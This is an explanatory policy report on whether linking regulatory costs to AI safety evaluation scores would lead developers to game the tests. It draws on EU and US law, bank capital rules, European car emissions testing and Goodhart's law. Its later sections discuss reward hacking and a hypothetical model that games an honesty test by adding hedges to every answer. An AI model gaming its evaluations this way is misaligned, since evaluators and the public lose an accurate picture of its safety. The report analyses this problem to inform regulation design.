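# Would tying regulatory costs to safety evaluation scores teach AI developers to optimize for looking safe?

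## Safety tests and how their results could set what a developer pays

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do dangerous things or tends to behave badly. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish some of the results, and since 2025 the European Union and several US states have made testing or disclosure compulsory. Under some proposals, a developer whose model did badly would also have to pay more, or hold more money in reserve, than one whose model did well. In this report, a "score-based charge" is any regulatory cost whose size depends on safety evaluation results, whether it is a reserve, a fee, a premium or a delay.

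The hope is that developers would build safer models to save money, but they might instead game the tests. Gaming a test means improving its result without a matching gain in what it is meant to measure. Developers can do this without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a team that trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score may be gaming the test without noticing. Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

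### Capability tests and behaviour tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. The tester might give the model access to a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in, or ask it to fix a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus. A low score on these tests makes the model look safe.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do. How often does it refuse to help with a weapon? Does it admit that a piece of work failed, and does it stay within the permissions that the user gave it? Here a high score looks safe. (Developers often publish failure rates instead, which flips the sign and changes nothing else.)

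So a developer that wanted to look safe would need its model to do badly on capability tests and well on behaviour tests. A model may score low on a hacking test because it cannot hack, because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or because its safeguards made it refuse. A rule based on capability scores therefore has to specify how hard the tester must try and whether the safeguards are on. A high behaviour score can mislead because it covers only the situations the tester thought to set up.

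Developers run most of these tests themselves. They have the model months before anyone else, and the computers to run it. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models, mostly by agreement with the developer. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test others with whatever access the developer grants.

### From a score to a cost

A regulator could tie a developer's costs to its safety test results in at least five ways, which differ in whether the cost changes gradually with the score or jumps at a threshold.

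- A reserve of capital, which the developer must keep available to pay for harm. A formula can set its size, so it can rise smoothly as results get worse. This is the design that most resembles bank regulation.
- A fee, per model or per year. It too can slide, though a regulator might prefer a few bands for simplicity.
- An insurance premium. Here the insurer does the pricing, and it can adjust the premium by small steps up to the point where it declines to offer cover at all. If the law makes cover compulsory, that refusal works as a ban.
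- A delay or refusal of release. This normally jumps: a model on the right side of the line ships and a model on the wrong side waits. Take an imaginary developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue, and suppose that its next model would add a tenth to that. A 30-day wait forgoes about $164 million in sales.
- A fine. Fines attach to breaches, so a score can trigger one only if the law makes a bad score (or a release in spite of one) a breach. The amount may then vary with how serious the breach was.

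The shape of the fee affects which developers are most tempted to game the test. Suppose a behaviour test is marked out of 100. If the fee drops by $10 million for each point, one more point is worth $10 million to every developer, whatever its score. If the fee is instead a flat $500 million for any model below 70, a developer at 69 gains $500 million from one more point, while a developer at 40 gains nothing from one more point, or even ten. A sliding fee therefore gives every developer some temptation to game the test, while a threshold concentrates a stronger temptation on those close to the line, where a small error in the test also does the most damage.

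### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a compulsory test. Its strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

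The Commission's power to fine providers began a year later, in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the $20 billion developer means $600 million. None of this depends on a test score. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently infringe the Act, fail to supply information or supply misleading information, fail to comply with a measure the Commission has requested, or deny it access to a model for an evaluation. A developer that tests properly, gets an alarming result, reports it and deals with the risk therefore owes nothing. It could still be fined heavily for denying the Commission access to a model, even a harmless one.

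In the EU, test results can trigger stricter duties or intervention by the European Commission. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on criteria that include evaluations of its capabilities, so a strong capability result can help subject its provider to the stricter duties. Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to request mitigation measures where its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern, or to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

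In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it (the statute is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise,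 to design their own risk management, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a statement that violates the law, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. A developer that earns $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes.

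That last ground does give some test results legal force. If a developer's framework commits it to extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, a result above the threshold creates an obligation that California's attorney general can enforce. But the developer sets the threshold and may change it if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 and, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the details. Audits start in 2028. The auditor examines whether the developer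 has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are dangerous, and the developer may not make any part of the auditor's pay depend on the findings. In both New York and Illinois, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will also charge large developers a fee that divides the cost of running the scheme among them. In form, this fee is closer to a score-based charge than anything else in American law, but it does not depend on test results.

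None of the three states wrote a test or a passing mark into its statute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives a reason for this choice. It argues that regulation should begin with mandated transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. A charge tied to a named test would have this problem, since someone would have to keep replacing the test.

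Federal AI policy remains voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). It also creates classified benchmarks for advanced models (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). But it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

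Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants Congress to replace this with binding law. Amodei (2026) names five principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators to work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit to stop full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human involvement) and moderate the pace of the whole industry. As quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the proposal would have government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a model's release, and even a company's internal training or use of it, if the risk to the public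 were unacceptable.

This would attach a far larger consequence to test results than any American law does now, but that consequence would be a veto rather than a charge. Amodei also suggests a waiting period during which a model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help build its successors, which might work as an indirect charge. Somebody would have to measure "significantly greater", presumably with capability tests, and a developer whose model scored just below the threshold would avoid the wait.

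As of December 2026, the EU requires safety tests, the American states require developers to disclose theirs, and both penalize developers that break the rules. None of these regimes ties what a developer pays to a safety score. Score-based charges are still a proposal, so evidence on how firms respond to them has to come from elsewhere.

### Why banks are the usual comparison

It comes mostly from banking, where for about two decades regulators have let a firm's own risk measurements determine how much a rule costs it.

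Most of the money a bank lends belongs to depositors and other creditors. Regulators want the bank's shareholders to take the loss if loans go bad, so they set a capital requirement, the minimum amount of shareholders' money that the bank must fund itself with. To calculate it, the bank multiplies the value of each loan or other asset by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier assets, so riskier lending requires more capital. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The basic minimum in the Basel standard, the international agreement on bank capital, is 8% of that sum.

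Under the standardised approach, the rulebook sets the risk weight. Alternatively, a bank can use an internal model, its own statistical model of its risks, which its supervisor must approve. For a loan, the model mainly estimates the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within the next year. A formula in the Basel rules turns that estimate into a risk weight.

The example is a $1 million loan to a company with no credit rating. The internal-model rows assume the loan is unsecured and has two and a half years to run, and that the bank would lose 45% of the money if the company defaulted.

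| How the bank gets the risk weight | Risk weight | Capital for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach | 100% | $80,000 |
| Internal model, probability of default 1% | 92% | about $74,000 |
| Internal model, probability of default 0.5% | 70% | about $56,000 |

The borrower is the same in every row. Between the second row and the third, nothing has changed except the bank's opinion of it, and the bank needs $18,000 less of its shareholders' money. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the gap is six percentage points, the more cheerful estimate saves the bank roughly $1,100 a year on this loan, or $110 million a year on $100 billion of loans like it. (A later rule, the output floor, limits how far internal models can pull down a bank's total.)

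A developer that runs its own safety evaluations is in much the same position as a bank with an internal model, because it produces the number that sets its own payment. A fixed test run by a government institute would be closer to the standardised approach. In either case, a score-based charge would need an equivalent of the risk weight, a published rule that converts a result on a hacking or honesty test into dollars.

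That rule would be harder to write than the bank version. A probability of default is a forecast of a definite event, and within a year the borrower has either paid or not. Before a score of 85 on an honesty test could serve as a forecast, someone would have to work out how much harm it implies and how likely that harm is.

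## The case for charging riskier models more

It is hard to write a rule that bases charges on test results, but without one the law misses a chance to encourage further improvement. Suppose the law only requires every model to score at least 70 on a behaviour test. A developer whose model scores 60 has to improve it, but once the model reaches 70, the law gives the developer no reason to aim for 80 or 90, which would take researchers, computing time and perhaps weeks of delay.

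If a charge falls with every gain in safety, a developer whose model scores 70 can still save money by improving it, and so can one whose model scores 90. The regulator does not have to know what an improvement costs each of them. A developer that can make its model safer for less than it would save will do so, and the others will pay the charge. Economists have long made the same argument for pollution taxes.

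The threat of lawsuits should already supply some of this incentive, but only up to a point, because no company can pay out more than it has. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this limit leaves AI firms without a financial reason to keep adding precautions. The post gives an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus. For a developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue, $16 trillion is 800 years of sales. Damages of $1 trillion would almost certainly bankrupt it too, so the prospect of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend money on reducing a $16 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one. A charge that the developer pays in advance avoids this problem.

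### Why bank regulators moved away from coarse categories

The Basel Committee released its first accord on bank capital, now known as Basel I, in July 1988. According to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), members wanted to stop capital standards from eroding and to remove the advantage that laxer national rules gave some banks. The accord sorted assets into a few broad categories, and almost any loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%. A bank therefore needed the same capital for a loan to a profitable utility as for an equal loan to a firm close to bankruptcy. The weaker firm would pay more interest, so the bank could earn more on the same capital by taking the larger risk.

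Prakash writes in *Evolution of the Basel Framework on Bank Capital Regulation* that more than 100 countries adopted the 8% minimum, but that rapid financial innovation exposed its deficiencies and the need for more flexible and risk-sensitive standards. The committee adopted a successor, Basel II, in 2004. The proposals for Basel II called for capital requirements that reflected the individual debtor's risk as well as the debtor's category, according to *International banking regulation*.

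Under Basel II, the bank in the earlier loan example could hold $18,000 less capital by choosing a borrower half as likely to default, while Basel I would have required the same capital for either borrower.

AI law in December 2026 is somewhat coarse, as Basel I was. California bases its main duties on revenue and computing power, so two large developers have the same statutory duties even if only one has a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons.

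### A bank-style reserve for AI developers

On the forum LessWrong, Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, has proposed a Basel-style reserve for AI companies. He compares today's leading AI companies to bank trading desks before the 2008 crisis. After the crisis, policymakers made banks give their risk managers more say over what traders did. AI companies have hired alignment researchers, who try to make models do what people intend, but they pay these researchers partly in company stock. Chatwell sees a moral hazard in this because the researchers profit from the growth of the company they should be checking.

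Under the proposal, each company would hold a reserve equal to a percentage of its token revenue, the money customers pay to use its models, usually billed by the token (a fragment of text). The percentage would depend on what the model can do and how much evidence there is that it is safe. Chatwell offers the tiers below as an illustration. The last column applies them to the $20 billion developer, assuming all its revenue is token revenue.

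| Tier | Safety evidence | Output with formal proof | Reserve, share of token revenue | Reserve for the $20 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded or specialised model | Formally verified limits on output, restricted domain | More than 80% | 1–3% | $0.2–0.6 billion |
| 2. General frontier model, audited | Passes standard evaluations, robust outside red-teaming | Partial | 5–10% | $1–2 billion |
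| 3. High-capability black box | Reasoning that nobody can verify, autonomous capability | Low or none | 20–35% or more | $4–7 billion or more |

Safety evaluations matter most at the boundary between the second and third tiers, because passing them helps a general-purpose model qualify for the lower reserve. An autonomous model that passes every standard evaluation fits part of each tier's description, so a regulator would have to decide which tier applies.

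Chatwell gives two reasons for preferring a reserve to insurance. The first is that insurance and lawsuits mainly compensate people after a loss, while a reserve affects the company's balance sheet beforehand. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because an insurer also collects its premium beforehand and can raise it when a model tests badly. The second reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that premiums could adjust ahead of losses only if investors had a market for trading protection against misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Many companies might want to buy such protection, but it is unclear who would sell it. Chatwell concedes that this argument may leave out something important.

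Chatwell also expects the stock market to strengthen the incentive. If investors foresee that a company's next model will need a large reserve, they will value the company less today, so its managers will feel the cost before the reserve is due. Chatwell expects this to make AI companies more cautious, but not to end the race between them.

All of this depends on the measurements. Chatwell says they must be credible and "robust to gaming", and that independent alignment researchers should probably produce and check them. One candidate measure is the share of a model's output that someone can prove correct. Since a provably correct answer can still serve a bad purpose, Chatwell would add adversarial testing (red-teaming), behaviour tests and more openness about how the model works. Independent testers would remove one obvious way to cheat, but the proposal does not explain how to stop a developer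 from training its model to do well on their tests.

One commenter objected to the comparison with banks. Banks hold capital because they lend to others and can spread financial losses through the economy, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods, with any financial losses a side effect. Chatwell agreed that the other harms matter more, but replied that the financial side is tangible and within policymakers' control, and is "probably the only stick they have to hand." Chatwell doubted that companies would set money aside for fines in advance, since doing so would lower their return on equity. Chatwell also raised the option of charging businesses that use AI models for the risk, so that developers would compete on alignment as well as on intelligence and price.

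The objection does defeat the argument that a reserve would pay for the damage. Even a $4 billion reserve would cover only a four-thousandth of $16 trillion in damage. The objection weakens the argument from incentives much less, because a reserve can make safety profitable without being large enough to compensate anyone. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a developer saves when its reserve shrinks.

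### What a smaller reserve is worth

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in revenue starts at the bottom of the third tier, where the reserve is 20% of revenue, or $4 billion. If it improves its model enough to qualify for the second tier, the reserve falls to at most 10%, or $2 billion, which frees at least $2 billion.

The release does not make the developer $2 billion richer, because it already owned the money. It could have kept the reserve in government bonds, but could not spend it on data centres or staff. (A bank has more freedom with its capital. The requirement concerns where its funding comes from, so the bank can lend the money out.) If the developer's investors expect a return of 10% a year, the release is worth about $200 million a year for as long as the developer stays in the lower tier, minus any interest the reserve would have earned. With bonds at 4%, for example, the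 saving would be $120 million a year.

Even so, $200 million a year is 1% of the developer's revenue, and more than the $164 million in sales it would lose by delaying its next model for 30 days. A safety programme that cost $150 million a year would pay for itself if it moved the developer into the second tier, whereas under a flat reserve it would not reduce the developer's regulatory costs.

However, the whole $200 million depends on crossing one boundary. Chatwell's table gives a range for each tier but no formula for setting the reserve within it, and no tier covers reserves between 10% and 20%. If the regulator fixed a single percentage for each tier, developers far from the boundary would have no reason to make a modest improvement, as with a flat fee that has a threshold. A sliding scale would support the argument better. Each percentage point off the reserve would release $200 million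 and save the developer $20 million a year, whether the reserve fell from 35% to 34% or from 6% to 5%.

### What happened when a laboratory test set carmakers' costs

Supporters of a score-based charge can argue that it would do some good even if developers partly gamed the tests. European car regulation offers a way to estimate how much.

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the carbon dioxide that new cars emit. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) reports that each manufacturer's cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre, with an allowance for heavier cars. The limit took effect in stages from 2012 and applied in full from 2015. The penalty for exceeding it started at €5 per car for the first gram and rose to €95 for each gram above 134. A manufacturer whose cars emitted the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed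 €1,280 on every car it sold, when the average car cost €22,250.

All these figures came from a laboratory test. A driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a set of rollers while instruments measured the exhaust. Manufacturers paid the laboratories, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to send in a modified car. They taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds in the test. (The Volkswagen scandal involved the same test but a different pollutant.)

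Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured how much fuel cars used on the road from the fuel-card records of 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Drivers entered their mileage at each fill-up, so the economists could calculate fuel use per distance driven and compare it with the official rating. Cars from the start of the sample, in the late 1990s, used about 12% more fuel than their rating, while cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. The gap widened for every major manufacturer, and it began to widen sharply at about the time the policy arrived. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the improvement in official ratings since then was false.

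Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other people. That could distort the size of the gap in any one year, but it would explain the growth only if their driving had changed over time relative to everyone else's. *Real-world fuel consumption of popular European passenger car models* (2015), from the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the same trend in a broader sample of almost 600,000 cars in six countries, where the gap had grown from 8% to 40%. It reached 45% for company cars and 36% for private ones.

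Roughly a third of the measured improvement was real. Reynaert reaches a similar figure by measuring only how much faster cars improved after the announcement than before it. Official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011. After allowing for changes in size and power, Reynaert finds that ratings improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but emissions on the road improved only about 0.7 points faster. About 30% of the extra improvement was therefore real, and 70% was gaming.

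Several countries also began to tax cars by their emissions in those years, so the European limit does not explain the whole change. To isolate its effect, Reynaert simulated the car market with and without the limit. Assuming the same 30:70 split, the limit cut actual emissions by about 5%, against a target of 18%. With a test that manufacturers could not game, the cut would have been 12.6%. Gaming therefore eliminated more than half of the achievable reduction, but not all of it.

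It is less clear whether the 5% cut was worth having. In the simulation, buyers lose €2.6 billion and manufacturers lose €0.6 billion over the lifetime of one year's new cars, for a climate benefit of about €0.3 billion. The total becomes positive, at €0.9 billion, only after Reynaert adds fuel savings that buyers had not properly valued and a generous estimate of the benefits of having fewer cars on the road. Without gaming, the total would have been €2.9 billion. The car example is therefore stronger evidence that a gamed measure can produce real improvement than that the improvement is worth its cost.

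Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers probably gained from the gaming, even when it fooled them. Gaming misleads buyers about their future fuel bills, but it also saves the manufacturer the cost of meeting the limit honestly, and some of that saving reaches buyers as lower prices. In the simulations, the price effect was much larger. The economists caution that this does not make gaming good for society, because the calculation leaves out the pollution. Similarly, an AI developer's customers might get cheaper models while the public bore the risk that the tests had missed.

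### Why a sliding charge might do better than the car rule

The European penalty rose gram by gram, but every manufacturer met the full target by 2014, so in practice the rule worked as a pass mark. In Reynaert and Sallee's model, a car's official rating *m* equals its true fuel consumption *x* minus the amount of gaming *g*, and *m* may not exceed a limit *σ*. A manufacturer exactly at the limit has *x* = *σ* + *g*, so each unit of gaming replaces one unit of real improvement by letting the manufacturer sell a car that truly consumes one unit more.

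If the regulator replaces the limit with a charge of *t* for each unit of *m*, the manufacturer pays *t*(*x* − *g*) per car. Cutting true consumption by one unit saves it *t* however large *g* is, so gaming doesn't change its incentive to make real improvements.

Some invented costs for the $20 billion developer illustrate this. On the sliding scale, each percentage point off its reserve saves it $20 million a year. Suppose real safety work could take off the first point for $8 million a year, the second for $16 million and the third for $24 million, and gaming could take off a point for $1 million. If the law demanded only a three-point improvement, the developer would game all three points and do no safety work. Under the sliding scale, it would game as much as it could, but it would also do the first two pieces of safety work, because each saves more than it costs.

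There is some evidence that steps in a schedule invite gaming. Reynaert and Sallee cite two studies, one of a Japanese fuel-economy standard and one of car taxes, that found manipulation around the steps in each. But steps also make manipulation easier to detect, since researchers can compare the cars on either side of a step. The European limit applied to each manufacturer's average and had no such steps, yet manufacturers still gamed the test.

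The argument for a sliding charge also assumes, as the model does, that gaming and real improvement have separate costs. If the same researchers do both, gaming the test leaves them less time for safety work. The scale must also be long enough that a developer can't reach the lowest reserve by gaming alone, because further safety work saves it nothing once it gets there.

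## The case that the charge would buy better scores instead of safer models

The case against the charge starts from the premise that the costs of gaming evaluations and improving safety are linked. If both need the same people, a developer facing a charge could move them to gaming and do less real safety work than it would have done without the charge.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns were in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets, and told a conference in Sydney that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure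 is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited evidence.

Most people now quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about audits of British universities. She complained that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

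*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first effect alone would leave a regulator with a score that carried little information. The second is worse because it implies that the safety work itself could suffer.

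### How a score comes apart from safety

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and the remedies differ.

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when everyone behaves well. If a score equals true safety plus random error, the model with the best score will usually be both safer and luckier than average. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best. If the versions' true safety has a standard deviation of 3 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 4, the winner will on average score 7.7 points above a typical version, with 2.8 points coming from greater safety and 4.9 from luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this. But a regulator that knew the size of the error could discount the score, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems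 in the theory of AI agents, describes this form of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to beat. The team also ends up, on average, with a safer model than if it had chosen at random.

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. A safety test might reward a model for admitting that its work could be wrong. Among ordinary models, those that admit this more often may well be more honest. But a model that added the admission to every answer would get full marks, and the admission would be useless to its users. This failure is harder to predict than random error, and a charge pushes every developer towards the extreme end of the scale, where the regulator has the least experience.

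Causal Goodhart happens when a regulator breaks a correlation by acting on it. Developers with large safety teams may tend to publish long safety reports and build safer models. If a regulator noticed this link and lowered the charge for longer reports, developers would write longer reports without necessarily making their models safer.

The last kind, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In their notation, the reward adds the regulator's measure to a person's existing goal. A score-based charge would do the same to a developer, which would want a good score in addition to whatever it wanted before.

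*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four kinds as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" for AI tests, because a symptom such as a high score with doubtful safety could have several causes, and identifying which kind has occurred takes evidence of the mechanism.

The damage from Goodhart's law also varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, and that pursuing the measure can make the goal worse when such gaps are fairly common. A safety test would carry this risk if a few tricks could add 40 points to a score, and much less of it if the best available trick added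 two.

Designers of scoring schemes do not always take this problem so seriously. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that regulators and insurers would use as a licence to operate. A system would get marks from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and under the default rule for high-risk uses it would have to reach the threshold on all five. Saparning says the scheme prevents "metric gaming" because it requires real logs and test reports, which nobody can later alter without detection. That would stop a developer from forging a result, but it would not stop the team with ten versions from submitting a genuine report on the winning one.

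### Paying for one task among several

None of this yet explains why a company would cut back on real safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied a reason. They start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and preferred a fixed wage. (There is also plain cheating. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

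If a job consists of a single task, paying for results gets more results. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker two tasks, let the employer measure only one, and asked how much the employer should pay for each unit of it. When the measurement is exact, their answer reduces to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. If the unmeasured work is also worth 1 per unit, the employer should pay 0.5 per unit of measured work. If it is worth 2, the employer should pay nothing for measured results, and above 2 it should penalise them. Measurement error reduces the best payment further if the worker dislikes risk.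 But if the two tasks help each other, the fraction is negative, and the employer should pay more than it would for the measured task alone.

Their starkest result is about a builder working on someone's home. The homeowner can tell whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed makes the builder put all effort into speed, so the best contract pays a fixed amount. This result depends on the strong assumptions that time spent on one task comes straight out of the other and that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus.

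Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality. By the same reasoning, a regulator has a stronger case for charging for bad test results if someone can also inspect the parts of a developer's safety work that the tests don't cover. Without that inspection, the equivalent of the fixed wage is a charge that doesn't depend on the score.

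### A small model of the developer's choice

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real developer. A developer chooses an amount of real safety effort, *a*, and an amount of gaming, *g*, to make the following as large as possible:

*va* + *t*(*a* + *mg*) − (*a*² + *g*²)/2 − *θag*

The first term reflects the developer's own wish for safety, which gives it *v* for each unit of real effort even without a charge. The second term is the effect of the charge, with each point of the test score, *a* + *mg*, saving the developer *t*. Here *m* is how far a unit of gaming moves the score compared with a unit of real effort. (In the car model, *m* stood for a car's official rating.) The squared terms make each further unit of effort cost more than the last. In the final term, *θ* measures how much the two efforts compete, and a positive *θ* makes real safety work more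 costly for a developer that is also gaming.

The developer adds each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For real effort, that means *v* + *t* = *a* + *θg*. For gaming, it means *tm* = *g* + *θa*, or *g* = 0 if even the first unit would cost more than it brings in. The table uses *v* = 1 and *θ* = 0.5.

| Situation | Real safety effort | Gaming | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
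| No charge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charge of 1, gaming moves the score as much as real effort (*m* = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Charge of 1, gaming moves the score three times as much (*m* = 3) | 0.67 | 2.67 | 8.67 |

The same charge doubles real effort when gaming is weak and cuts it by a third when gaming is powerful. The score rises in both cases, but it rises far more when real effort falls. A regulator that could see only the last column would therefore mistake the bottom row for the best result.

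Solving the two equations together shows that, once the developer has started gaming, raising the charge increases real effort if *θ* × *m* is less than 1 and reduces it if the product is more than 1. With *θ* at 0.5, raising the charge therefore reduces real effort when gaming is more than twice as effective as real work on the test.

The size of the charge matters too. Even when gaming is three times as effective, a charge of up to 0.2 produces no gaming, and at 0.2 real effort is a fifth higher than with no charge. Above that level, gaming begins to displace real work. At 0.5, real effort falls back to its no-charge level, and at 2 the developer does no real safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point in a footnote about workers who can manipulate the measure. If manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the honest work the incentive encourages.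 So the argument supports keeping the charge small when developers can game the test, but not necessarily setting it to zero.

The charge can also make it more profitable for a developer to game the evaluations than to do safety work. For the $20 billion developer, each percentage point off the reserve was worth $20 million a year, which justified two safety projects, at $8 million and $16 million. Suppose its safety team has time for only two projects a year, and a gaming project costs $3 million and takes off three points. Two gaming projects would leave the developer $114 million better off, compared with $16 million for the two safety projects. If it would have done both safety projects without the charge, the public loses them because of the charge.

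### Does any limited test lead to gaming?

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask argument to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking is when an AI model gets a high score from its evaluators without doing what they wanted. In this version of the argument, the model is the worker and its designer is the employer, so the result applies to companies only by analogy.

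They assume that good work has several dimensions, that any evaluation covers only some of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. The model gives some weight to the evaluation and some to what the designer wants. From this they prove that the model never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would choose, and normally puts in less. The result is always worth less to the designer than the ideal. This holds for any training method that fits the assumptions, which is why they call reward hacking an equilibrium and not a bug.

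Even if this distortion always occurs, it may be small. Suppose two dimensions of quality are equally valuable but only one is tested, and a model with 10 units of effort gives equal weight to the test and to the designer's wishes. If quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer would want five units on each, but the model spends eight on the tested dimension and two on the other. Total quality falls from 4.47 to 4.24, or about 5%.

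The proof also holds total effort fixed and compares the outcome with an ideal rather than with a world without the test. But a regulator would impose a charge precisely to make developers spend more on safety. In the example, about 11% more effort would make up for the whole loss, even if the model divided it just as badly. That is reassuring only if extra quality on one dimension can compensate for poor quality on another, as Wang and Huang assume for simplicity. The extra effort would not be reassuring in the case of the careless builder, or of a model that is honest on every test but helps a stranger make a virus.

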